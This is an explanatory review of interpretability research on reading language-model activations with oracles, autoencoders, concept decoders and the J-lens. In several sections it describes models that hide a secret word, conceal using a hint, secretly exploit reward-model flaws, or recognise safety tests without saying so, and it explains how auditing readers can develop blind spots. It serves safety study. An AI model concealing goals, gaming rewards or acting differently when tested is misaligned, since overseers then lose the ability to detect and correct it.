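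Another of their tests is better evidence that oracles read more than text. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, shuffling details such as favourite foods and sports so that names gave no clue to them. They then gave each model a prompt containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food. For the three open-weight models, oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time. These rates are low, but nobody could have worked out the answers from the prompts alone.

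### Describing an activation without a question

An oracle can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic avoid this restriction by training two models together. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the subject model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.

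Training makes the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to the original h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor get closest to the original. After training, the systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

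This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in early runs the text sometimes became gibberish while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. They later tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the words' ordinary meanings.

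A readable description may still be wrong about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' accuracy in several ways, starting with five tests where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores improved during training, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score of the system for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

They also edited descriptions to see how the model's output changed. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house".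 The method worked only about half the time.

That edit might just have promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. However, its preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

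The best confirmation of the descriptions came from training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it, as if the user were secretly a native speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

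### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so in its response. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description of the activations at each token, and flagged the response if a grading model judged that any description referred to a test. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

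The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions from inside Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations.

No one can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect its beliefs. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried, although several of the differences were within noise. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

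These results agree with one another, but they could also arise because the verbalizer describes the genre of a text. Such a verbalizer would mention exams when given an exam question, whatever the model suspects. The researchers tried to exclude such cases, yet one description they list as showing awareness is "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to the format of SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. The experiment with the added vector leaves the prompt unchanged, but the vector goes directly into the activation that the verbalizer reads. The experiment therefore shows that the verbalizer can detect the vector, but is weaker evidence about what the model believes without it.

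The activations seem to contain information about testing that the model leaves out of its replies. It is harder to say whether this amounts to a belief or whether the model acts on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, which claims more than these experiments show.

The method can also miss suspicion that the model states in writing. In one evaluation, where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A low rate of suspicion in the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

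### Predictive concept decoders

An activation oracle receives whole activations, so it is hard to tell what its answer depends on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make this easier to check by passing the activations through a narrow bottleneck. An encoder picks out the few concepts that are most active at each token, and a decoder, which is a language model, answers questions from those concepts alone:

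a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · a + b)

W₁ and b score the activation a against 32,768 learned concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector for the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question as input, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on 48-token passages of web text. The subject model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed the first 32 tokens. The encoder received the subject's activations for the last 16 of those, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the subject assumes about its user.

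They tested the system on secret hints. They asked the subject for each prime number from the 9,950th to the 9,999th and confirmed that it didn't know the answers. Then they repeated the questions with a "top-secret shortcut" in the user's message that gave the answer, and the subject got them right. They gave the decoder activations from the user's message and asked it, "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" For comparison, they also asked the subject whether it had used any.

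The subject model's replies usually did not disclose that it had used the hint, and one gave "clever math and a dash of computational magic" as the explanation. The decoder's output revealed the hint far more often. The decoder performed best when the researchers removed the bottleneck at test time, and a LatentQA model performed almost as well. When limited to 16 concepts per token, the decoder did not begin to reveal the hint until it had trained on 72 million tokens of web text.

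This is a good demonstration that reading a model's activations can succeed where asking the model fails, but it doesn't test whether activations can reveal something absent from the text. The hint was in the user's message, and the readers received activations from that message. One LatentQA answer repeated the number in the hint. The evidence that the subject used the hint is that it couldn't answer without one, not anything the decoder found. The best version also lacked the bottleneck that makes answers checkable.

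### Invented readings

The oracles that gave the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem are an extreme case of inventing answers. Researchers have different ways to measure how often readers do this, but none is fully satisfactory.

Karvonen and colleagues compare the oracles' answers with a known secret. This gives a clear error rate, but only for models in which somebody planted a secret. The error rate doesn't help with a new model, because the oracles never learned to express uncertainty.

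Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a small Claude model extract each claim that a description made about the text and compare it with what the subject had read. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean royal records, for example, a description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more useful in other ways.

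They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstructor did. Deleting true claims hurt more on average, but the effect was too noisy to determine whether any one claim was true. More fundamentally, these checks cover only claims about the text. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model is thinking, and there is no text to compare that with. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration that includes a secret-word game, carries a warning that explanations may be incorrect.

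Asking a question may make fabrication worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores by about 10 points. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a query about electronic locks as it did, its answer was a made-up story about memorable brand names. They argue that a question suggests what a good answer would look like, whereas a verbalizer gets no such cue. This seems right, although verbalizers also fabricate a lot without that cue.

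Huang and colleagues compare the decoder's answers with the concepts the encoder passed to it. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it typically cites concern for the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description covering legal matters. The same description also covered full stops and references to future events, so this concept may be active on all sorts of prompts. We would need to know how often it appears on harmless ones.

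The paper's other example is stronger. Llama often ranks 9.11 as greater than 9.9, and the decoder's descriptions of its activations referred to times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the encoder's most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had also found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake. The agreement between decoder and encoder makes the explanation plausible, but only the suppression experiment shows that dates cause the error.

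### An oracle that learns not to name a word

A reader can also fail by leaving something out. Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a suspicious model's own activations can make it much worse at naming the secret. An auditor might reasonably train an oracle this way because those activations differ somewhat from the original model's.

They trained oracles with the same examples and settings as the base oracle, but on activations from their Taboo subjects. They then compared three kinds of oracle on each subject. For the moon subject, these were the base oracle, oracles trained on subjects with other words, and the oracle trained on the moon subject itself. The table gives the share of answers that contained the right word when users asked for hints, averaged over the five words.

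| Subjects | Base oracle | Oracles trained on other words | Oracle trained on the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, 100% Taboo data | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Cooperative, 50% Taboo data | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Strict, 100% Taboo data | 44% | 39% | 37% |
| Strict, 50% Taboo data (three words only) | 48% | 47% | 44% |

Bersia and Gaintseva present the figures in the first row as averages over prompting conditions, but their detailed results show that these figures come from the hint condition alone. The averages over all five conditions are 64%, 35% and 14%.

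In the first row, training the oracle on any Taboo subject lowers the rate at which it names the word by 23 percentage points, and training it on the subject with the same word lowers the rate by another 36. The second drop is the blind spot, which appears for all five words. For example, the oracle trained on the leaf subject named "leaf" in 14% of its answers, while oracles trained on other words did so in 49%.

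The blind spot is much smaller in the other rows. Mixing ordinary chat into the subject's training shrinks it to about 7 points, and for strict subjects it is 2 or 3 points, which could easily be chance. Under the fixed-text condition, most of the drop in recovery occurs whichever word the oracle was trained on. For cooperative subjects with pure Taboo data, recovery falls from 68% with the base oracle to 4% with oracles trained on other words, and to less than 1% with the oracle trained on the same word.

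The best evidence that the blind spot concerns a particular word comes from a subject with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". Every oracle reads the same activations from this subject, so differences between subjects can't affect the comparison. The table shows the average probability each oracle gave each word when users asked for hints.

| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.060 | 0.320 |
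| Trained on the leaf subject | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on the moon subject | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Training on the leaf subject cuts the probability of "leaf" by a factor of more than five but lowers the probability of "moon" by only a quarter. Training on the moon subject cuts the probability of "moon" by more than half and leaves the probability of "leaf" about the same.

One likely explanation for the blind spot is that the moon subject's activations carry some trace of "moon" whatever the text is about. The oracle's training questions concern things like tone and sentiment, so "moon" is almost never the right answer, and the oracle would learn to ignore that part of the activation. This would also explain why the blind spot is smaller for subjects trained partly on ordinary chat, if chat weakens the trace. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this explanation directly.

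### Where the word gets lost

Bersia and Gaintseva use three kinds of evidence to argue that the oracle picks up the word from the activations but does not write it, rather than failing to pick it up.

First, they trained linear probes on the oracle's own activations to predict the subject's secret word. Under hints, the probes were right about 93% of the time at layer 33 of 36, compared with 20% for guessing. The probes did almost equally well on the base oracle and the oracles with blind spots.

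This is weaker than it looks because Bersia and Gaintseva averaged the activations over the oracle's whole answer, including its guess. If the leaf oracle always writes "tree" when it reads the leaf subject, a probe could learn that "tree" means "leaf", even if nothing inside the oracle represents "leaf". The early-layer results make this a serious worry. Bersia and Gaintseva write that they add the subject's activations at the oracle's layer 18, yet the probes are about 98% accurate at layer 4. Unless the activations actually enter earlier, layer 4 can carry information about the subject only through the words the oracle has already written. Training the probe on the token just before the guess would avoid the problem.

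Their second kind of evidence comes from applying the logit lens to the oracle. At each layer they compared the rank of the secret word in the fine-tuned oracle with its rank in the base oracle:

Δ = log₁₀(rank in fine-tuned oracle / rank in base oracle)

A Δ of 0 means no difference, and a Δ of 2 means the rank is 100 times worse. Δ is small in the early layers, starts to rise around the middle and grows sharply towards the end. At layer 33, for cooperative subjects under hints, "moon" falls from rank 1 in the base oracle to 267 in the moon oracle, and "leaf" falls from 3 to 8,788 in the leaf oracle. In the late layers, these oracles clearly process the word differently from the base oracle. The small early values are less informative because the lens is unreliable in those layers.

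The third kind is an intervention. All of an oracle's training is in its adapter, so the researchers could switch the adapter off in six layers at a time. They did this for each cooperative oracle on its own word, with 20 recordings of hints. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag", the probability rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the base oracle's 0.76. For "leaf", it rose from 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.63 for the base oracle. Switching the adapter off in layers 12 to 17 also raised the probability for every word, while switching it off in the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero.

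This is the most convincing of the three because it shows that changes in the middle layers make the word harder for the oracle to read. But Bersia and Gaintseva tested only each oracle's own word. Training on any Taboo subject makes an oracle worse at reading in general, and removing these layers might undo some of that. If the moon oracle also got better at reading "leaf" without them, the middle layers would not explain why it has trouble with "moon" in particular.

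Under hints, each of the oracles trained on the cooperative book, flag and moon subjects typically ranked the right word second among its candidates. The wave oracle ranked it seventh and the leaf oracle 24th. An auditor who looked at the top ten candidates instead of the written answer would usually find four of the five words, but would still have to work out which candidate was right.

An oracle's confidence gives little indication that its answer is wrong. In an example with hints about a leaf, the leaf oracle gave its first choice an average probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. The base oracle was slightly less confident in its first choice, at 0.80, but gave "leaf" 0.63. When strict subjects refused to reveal their word, the fine-tuned oracles were nearly certain of their answers and never right, while the base oracle was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 300 equally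 likely words. For cooperative subjects under hints, however, the oracles with blind spots were on average less certain than the base oracle.

All these results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, and five common nouns, with one training run for each oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that other models, other ways of inserting activations, or more varied training data might change the results.

A result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggests that training a reader on the suspect model isn't always harmful. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits known flaws in a reward model, which scores answers during training. Their verbalizer started as a copy of this version and was trained on its activations over ordinary text. As training went on, the verbalizer's descriptions generally mentioned the secret more often. Unlike an oracle, which only has to answer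 the question, a verbalizer is rewarded for mentioning anything that helps to rebuild the activation. But because the verbalizer started as a copy of the subject, its weights may already have encoded the secret, and some of its descriptions may come from those weights instead of the activations.

An auditor who trains an oracle on a suspicious model should therefore also keep the base oracle and ask both the same questions. If only the base oracle names a concept, the auditor shouldn't dismiss the concept as an invention, because the other oracle may have learned to ignore it.

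## Telling a model to think of one thing while it writes another

In the silent-thought condition, a Taboo model has to think of a word that its prompt does not name. Researchers have given similar instructions to ordinary models. Their prompts name a concept, such as aquariums, and ask the model to think about it while copying an unrelated sentence. The model writes the same sentence whatever the concept is, so the reply contains no clues. There is also no trace of fine-tuning on the concept, because the model never had any. The weakness of this setup is that the prompt names the concept.

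### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.1. The reader was a concept vector for each word. To make one, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about aquariums." and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words in the same request:

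c(aquariums) = h(aquariums) − mean of h over 100 other words

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common, so what remains should mostly concern aquariums.

Lindsey then told the model to copy a sentence and, while doing so, either to think about aquariums or not to think about them. Lindsey computed the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept vector at each token of the copied sentence, in layers spread through the model. Vectors for unrelated words gave a baseline.

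In every model, the similarity was above the baseline with the instruction to think about the word, and lower with the instruction not to. The gap between the two usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. This gap is a difference between averages, and the similarity varied a lot between words and sentences. It also jumped at some tokens and not at others, with no obvious pattern. Older and less capable models tended to have larger gaps.

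Most models also stayed above the baseline when the prompt said not to think about the word. This cannot show that the instruction backfired, as it can when people are told not to think of a white bear, because Lindsey's baseline comes from other words rather than from a prompt that leaves out "aquariums". We would expect activations to resemble a word in the prompt more than one that isn't.

By the last layer, the similarity had fallen back to the baseline in Claude Opus 4.1 but was still above it in all the Claude 3 models. The last layer feeds the output layer, so in the older models the instruction may have made the word slightly more likely to appear in the text. Lindsey calls this a "motor impulse" and describes the newer models' representation as silent. The difference may arise only because a more capable model is more confident about the next word of the sentence, and this outweighs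 everything else in the last layers.

The concept vector may partly represent readiness to talk about aquariums, because Lindsey recorded it when the model was about to talk about them. Lindsey concedes that the signal could be a by-product of an intention to produce related words, although the prompt tells the model to write only the sentence.

### The Jacobian lens

A concept vector can only test for a word that the researcher already has in mind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which ranks the whole vocabulary, as the logit lens does, but also accounts for what later layers do to an activation.

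The idea is to nudge an activation slightly and work out how the model's final activations would change, both at the same token and at every later one. For very small nudges, the change is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The researchers averaged this matrix over tokens and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, token t′) / ∂h(this layer, token t), for all t′ at or after t

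Each layer has its own J. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's normalisation and output layer as usual:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The J-lens becomes the logit lens if J is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. Suppose a middle layer stores "orange" in a direction perpendicular to the one the output layer uses, and later layers rotate it into the output layer's direction. The logit lens would give "orange" a score of zero, while the J-lens would detect it because J includes the average rotation.

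In a single text, a nudge might make "orange" more likely for some accidental reason. Averaging over 1,000 texts should mostly cancel out such accidents, leaving directions that generally make the model more likely to output "orange" now or later.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", which never mentions spiders. "Spider" is the top concept in the J-lens readings at layers 22 to 24, before they shift to words like "legs" and "claws", but it appears in the logit lens readings only after layer 26.

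It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the correction between layers. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, assessed the method in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. He points out that a J-lens restricted to a single token does only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's benchmarks. Most of the measured gain comes from including words the model might say later. This makes sense for silent thoughts, which by definition are not the next word.

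The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a separate region or a subspace of the model. There are more tokens than dimensions, so without the limit of 25, these sums could probably produce any activation. At a typical token in the middle layers, about 25 directions are meaningfully active and together account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

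The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they contain concepts that persist from token to token, and after that they become predictions of the next word. The researchers call the middle layers a workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

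### Holding citrus fruits in mind

Gurnee and colleagues used this lens in their own version of the copying experiment, which they call directed modulation. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the activations at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly".

"Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. In other layers, the top words were "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused", which describe the task. In the last layers, the top word was "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

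In a second example, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then, in later layers, to "seven".

The researchers repeated this over many prompts and models, and added a task in which the model silently counts the characters in each line of a text it is reading. In the citrus and arithmetic tasks, a trial counted as a success if the target was the top word at any layer and any token of the copied text. This rule gives the target many chances, but the success rate was about zero when the prompt contained no instruction, so lucky hits can't explain the results.

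When a model was told to think about the concept, the target appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, usually more often in larger models. When it was told to ignore the concept, the rate was much lower but still above zero. The comparison with the white bear is fairer here than in Lindsey's experiment because the baseline prompt gives no instruction about the concept. But an instruction to ignore citrus fruits also mentions them, and the mention itself may cause the concept to appear.

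### The concept is already in the prompt

When a model copies "crookedly", its attention can still reach the words "citrus fruits" a few lines earlier. Some of that information could end up in the activations at "ook" even if the model isn't holding a thought in mind in any meaningful sense. Lindsey thinks something like this does happen. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens, probably do so fairly indiscriminately and pick up information about citrus fruits as a result.

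Comparing "think" with "don't think" addresses part of this objection, because both prompts contain the word. If attention picked up the word regardless of what the prompt said about it, there would be no gap between the two. So the surrounding instruction must make a difference.

Lindsey also tested whether any negative phrase weakens the model's representation of the word that follows it, using sentences that don't instruct the model, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", along with their positive versions. In Claude Opus 4.1, the gap between positive and negative was much smaller than with direct instructions, or absent. Offering a reward if the model thought about aquariums gave almost the same gap as a direct instruction. When the prompt instead made the user the one thinking ("If I think about aquariums"), the effect was again weak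 or absent. The model's activations evidently depend on who is supposed to do the thinking, which simple copying does not easily explain.

Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can prime it almost as strongly as an explicit instruction to focus on it, and that "Don't think about X" suppresses the concept less than "ignore X" does. If a mention alone produces most of the signal, the instruction to think adds little. The clearest effect of instructions may then be that "ignore" reduces the signal, which is a weaker kind of control than the word "concentrate" suggests.

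Readings that don't appear in the prompt are stronger evidence. An association with "citrus fruits" could supply "orange", but the model has to calculate "seven" from 3² − 2. Still, the order in which "nine" and "seven" appear does not prove that the model did the calculation while writing "crookedly". It may have worked out each number at the tokens of the expression, with attention copying the results across as they became available. Blocking attention between the sentence and the expression partway through the layers would help settle this.

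The researchers also changed what the model needed to know without naming the answer. They showed it a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked it to predict the next word, it gave a suitable adjective, "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared among the top ten lens readings. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three places in the same passage. The phrase "part of speech" might bring up grammatical terms in general, but it doesn't identify the right one.

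In another experiment, the model read a passage with fixed-width lines. When asked to continue the passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but the readings contained no numbers. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readings at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote a number. The researchers then replaced readings in the forties with readings in the sixties. This changed "46" to "65" and "F" to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The pattern held across 11 passages.

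In the letter task, the model uses a number that appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. It can't have copied that number from the prompt, as it could have done with the concept in the citrus example. But the model needs the number to answer the question, whereas it can copy a sentence about a painting without thinking about oranges.

I would also be careful about treating attention as a rival explanation in every case.

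A transformer can bring information from its prompt to a later token only through attention, so any concept it holds because of an instruction must arrive that way. The important questions are whether the instruction controls what arrives and whether the model can then use it.

### Reporting and swapping the concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tested this mainly by measuring how far an activation extends along the J-lens directions for two words, then swapping the two amounts and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

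In one test, the model silently picks an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer", "soccer" ranked high in the lens readings. When the researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

This result is not very surprising, because a J-lens direction is by definition one that makes a word more likely. A fairer test starts with concept vectors like Lindsey's, which don't depend on the lens. The researchers split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. At equal strength, swapping the J-space part succeeded 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder succeeded 5% of the time. So most of what a concept vector contains seems to have little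 to do with the model's ability to name the concept.

Swaps can also change answers that depend on an unstated concept. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. If the researchers swap "spider" for "ant", it answers 6. On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the swap does not work just because the "spider" direction contains a bit of "8".

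A test of avoidance resembles the game of Taboo. A passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it, and the model has to name either the implied country or a different one, depending on the instruction. Removing the "France" direction in the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to avoid France. The model apparently needs to represent the word in order to avoid saying it.

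This is good evidence that models can report and use the kind of concepts the J-lens finds, but not that they use every concept it finds. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. The swap had no effect when the model just continued the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish. "Orange" may also have no effect on the output while the model copies its sentence.

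### What reviewers and replications found

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind the workspace comparison, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They read the 3² − 2 example as the model holding a concept in mind during another task. But they also list differences from the brain. A human workspace keeps a thought going through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. All its past tokens also remain available to attention. This access to past tokens strengthens the objection about the prompt, because a model that can look back at "citrus fruits" at any point has less need to keep the thought active.

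One suggestion was to look for interference, since people find it hard to do two demanding things at once. The Anthropic researchers found that the model could represent two concepts at the same token, but had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while representing another concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe this loss in performance as moderate. It suggests some limit on capacity, which we would not obviously expect if the model were copying indiscriminately.

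In a second review, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single workspace. The J-lens selects directions for their influence on the output, so it may collect many representations that have little else in common.

Erik Hoel is harsher, arguing in the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* that the researchers dropped most requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability. He also objects that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. These complaints about the name and the method's novelty are reasonable, but they don't explain away the swaps or the effect of instructions on the readings.

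Nanda and two other researchers provided the most useful check by repeating several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the lens from only 25 short texts, which the original paper's tests suggest is enough.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Thinking of a concept while copying | Moderate success |
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
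| Concepts shared between languages | Reading and swapping both worked |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The copying result therefore isn't specific to Claude, though it seems weaker on Qwen. The two-step questions show that swaps can be misleading. If two concepts such as France and Paris have related directions, swapping one partly swaps the other, and the model may not be reasoning through the intermediate concept at all. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that the two outright failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or a less capable model.

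Nanda was surprised that telling a model to think about a topic made the topic more prominent than telling it not to, and had no good explanation for the mechanism. Lindsey guessed that because models often have to talk about a topic on request, training may have taught them to mark some parts of a prompt as worth attending to. An instruction to think about aquariums could trigger the same marking, even though the model never talks about them.

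## What unrelated text reveals about training

Finding "moon" in a model's activations while it multiplies 15 by 27 would be stranger than finding "aquarium" when the prompt tells it to think about aquariums. "Moon" might be active at that moment as part of what the model is computing, or fine-tuning might have shifted every activation slightly towards it, whatever the model is doing.

An auditor needs to distinguish a word that is active only at certain moments, which is a clue to what the model is doing then, from a constant shift, which is only a clue to how the model was trained.

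Researchers can look for a constant shift in a model's activations by averaging them over many unrelated texts. The effects of individual texts mostly cancel out, leaving the part of the activations that is the same for every text.

### Reading the difference on random web text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in five steps:

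1. Take 10,000 general texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on each text, and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts, which gives one vector for each of the five positions.
4. Turn each vector into words.
5. Add each vector, scaled up, to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see how the answers change.

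The first few tokens suit this purpose because the model has almost no text to react to yet.

For step 4, the logit lens worked, but a method called Patchscope worked better. The researchers give the model a prompt in which each line repeats a token after an arrow, so the natural continuation is to copy. They insert the difference vector at the last token and record what the model would write next.

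They applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Training data | Models |
|---|---|
| Invented documents that present false facts as true | 20 |
| Bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance | 6 |
| Taboo conversations for "smile", "leaf" or "gold" | 6 |
| Number sequences that make the model prefer cats | 1 |

A grading model that had a description of the training data judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words relevant to that data. These figures come from the best of the five positions, so an auditor who didn't know which position to use would do somewhat worse.

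The cat model's training data consisted only of numbers, yet Patchscope returned words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues added the difference to the model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply was about "cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 was given the readings to test whether they help someone who doesn't know what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models before guessing the purpose. A grader scored each guess from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad aim, and a score of 4 or more required specific details.

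| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no readings | 39% | 1% |

The agent with readings identified broad aims more than twice as well as the agent that could only chat, and details about 30 times as well. The second ratio is fragile, because one or two more successes for the chat-only agent would have roughly halved it. That agent's 1% success rate is presumably a share of individual runs, of which there were five per model, since 1% of 33 models is less than one model.

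The Taboo models are also an exception to the general pattern. The chatting agent did very well on them because their replies openly show that they are playing the game.

### Why training leaves a constant shift

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model that always favours that topic will predict the documents better, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so on unrelated text.

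They tested this by removing the shift. While the fine-tuned model read a text, they replaced the part of its activation that lies along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model:

h′ = h(fine-tuned) + ((h(original) − h(fine-tuned)) · d) d

Here d is the average difference scaled to length 1. If the explanation is right, the model should get worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

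The first prediction held for all three small models, each trained on false facts. The second held for the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but it declined about as much when the researchers replaced other directions. They suspect fine-tuning changed Gemma so much that putting back any part of the original model disrupts it.

The control directions were differences between the original model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. A random direction would be a weaker control because the model may barely use it, so replacing it would do nothing and make any other result look impressive. For the other two models, replacing the control directions had almost no effect.

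On this evidence, the models use the shift in the sense that their output depends on it. But it would be misleading to say a model is thinking about cakes whenever it reads a news article, because the shift is there whatever the article is about, and in two of the three models it only makes the predictions worse.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* by studying how a model can learn a fact that no single training example contains, as Taboo models do. They found that, in many published cases, LoRA fine-tuning essentially adds one constant vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards a general concept. They also trained such a vector from scratch and got the same generalisation.

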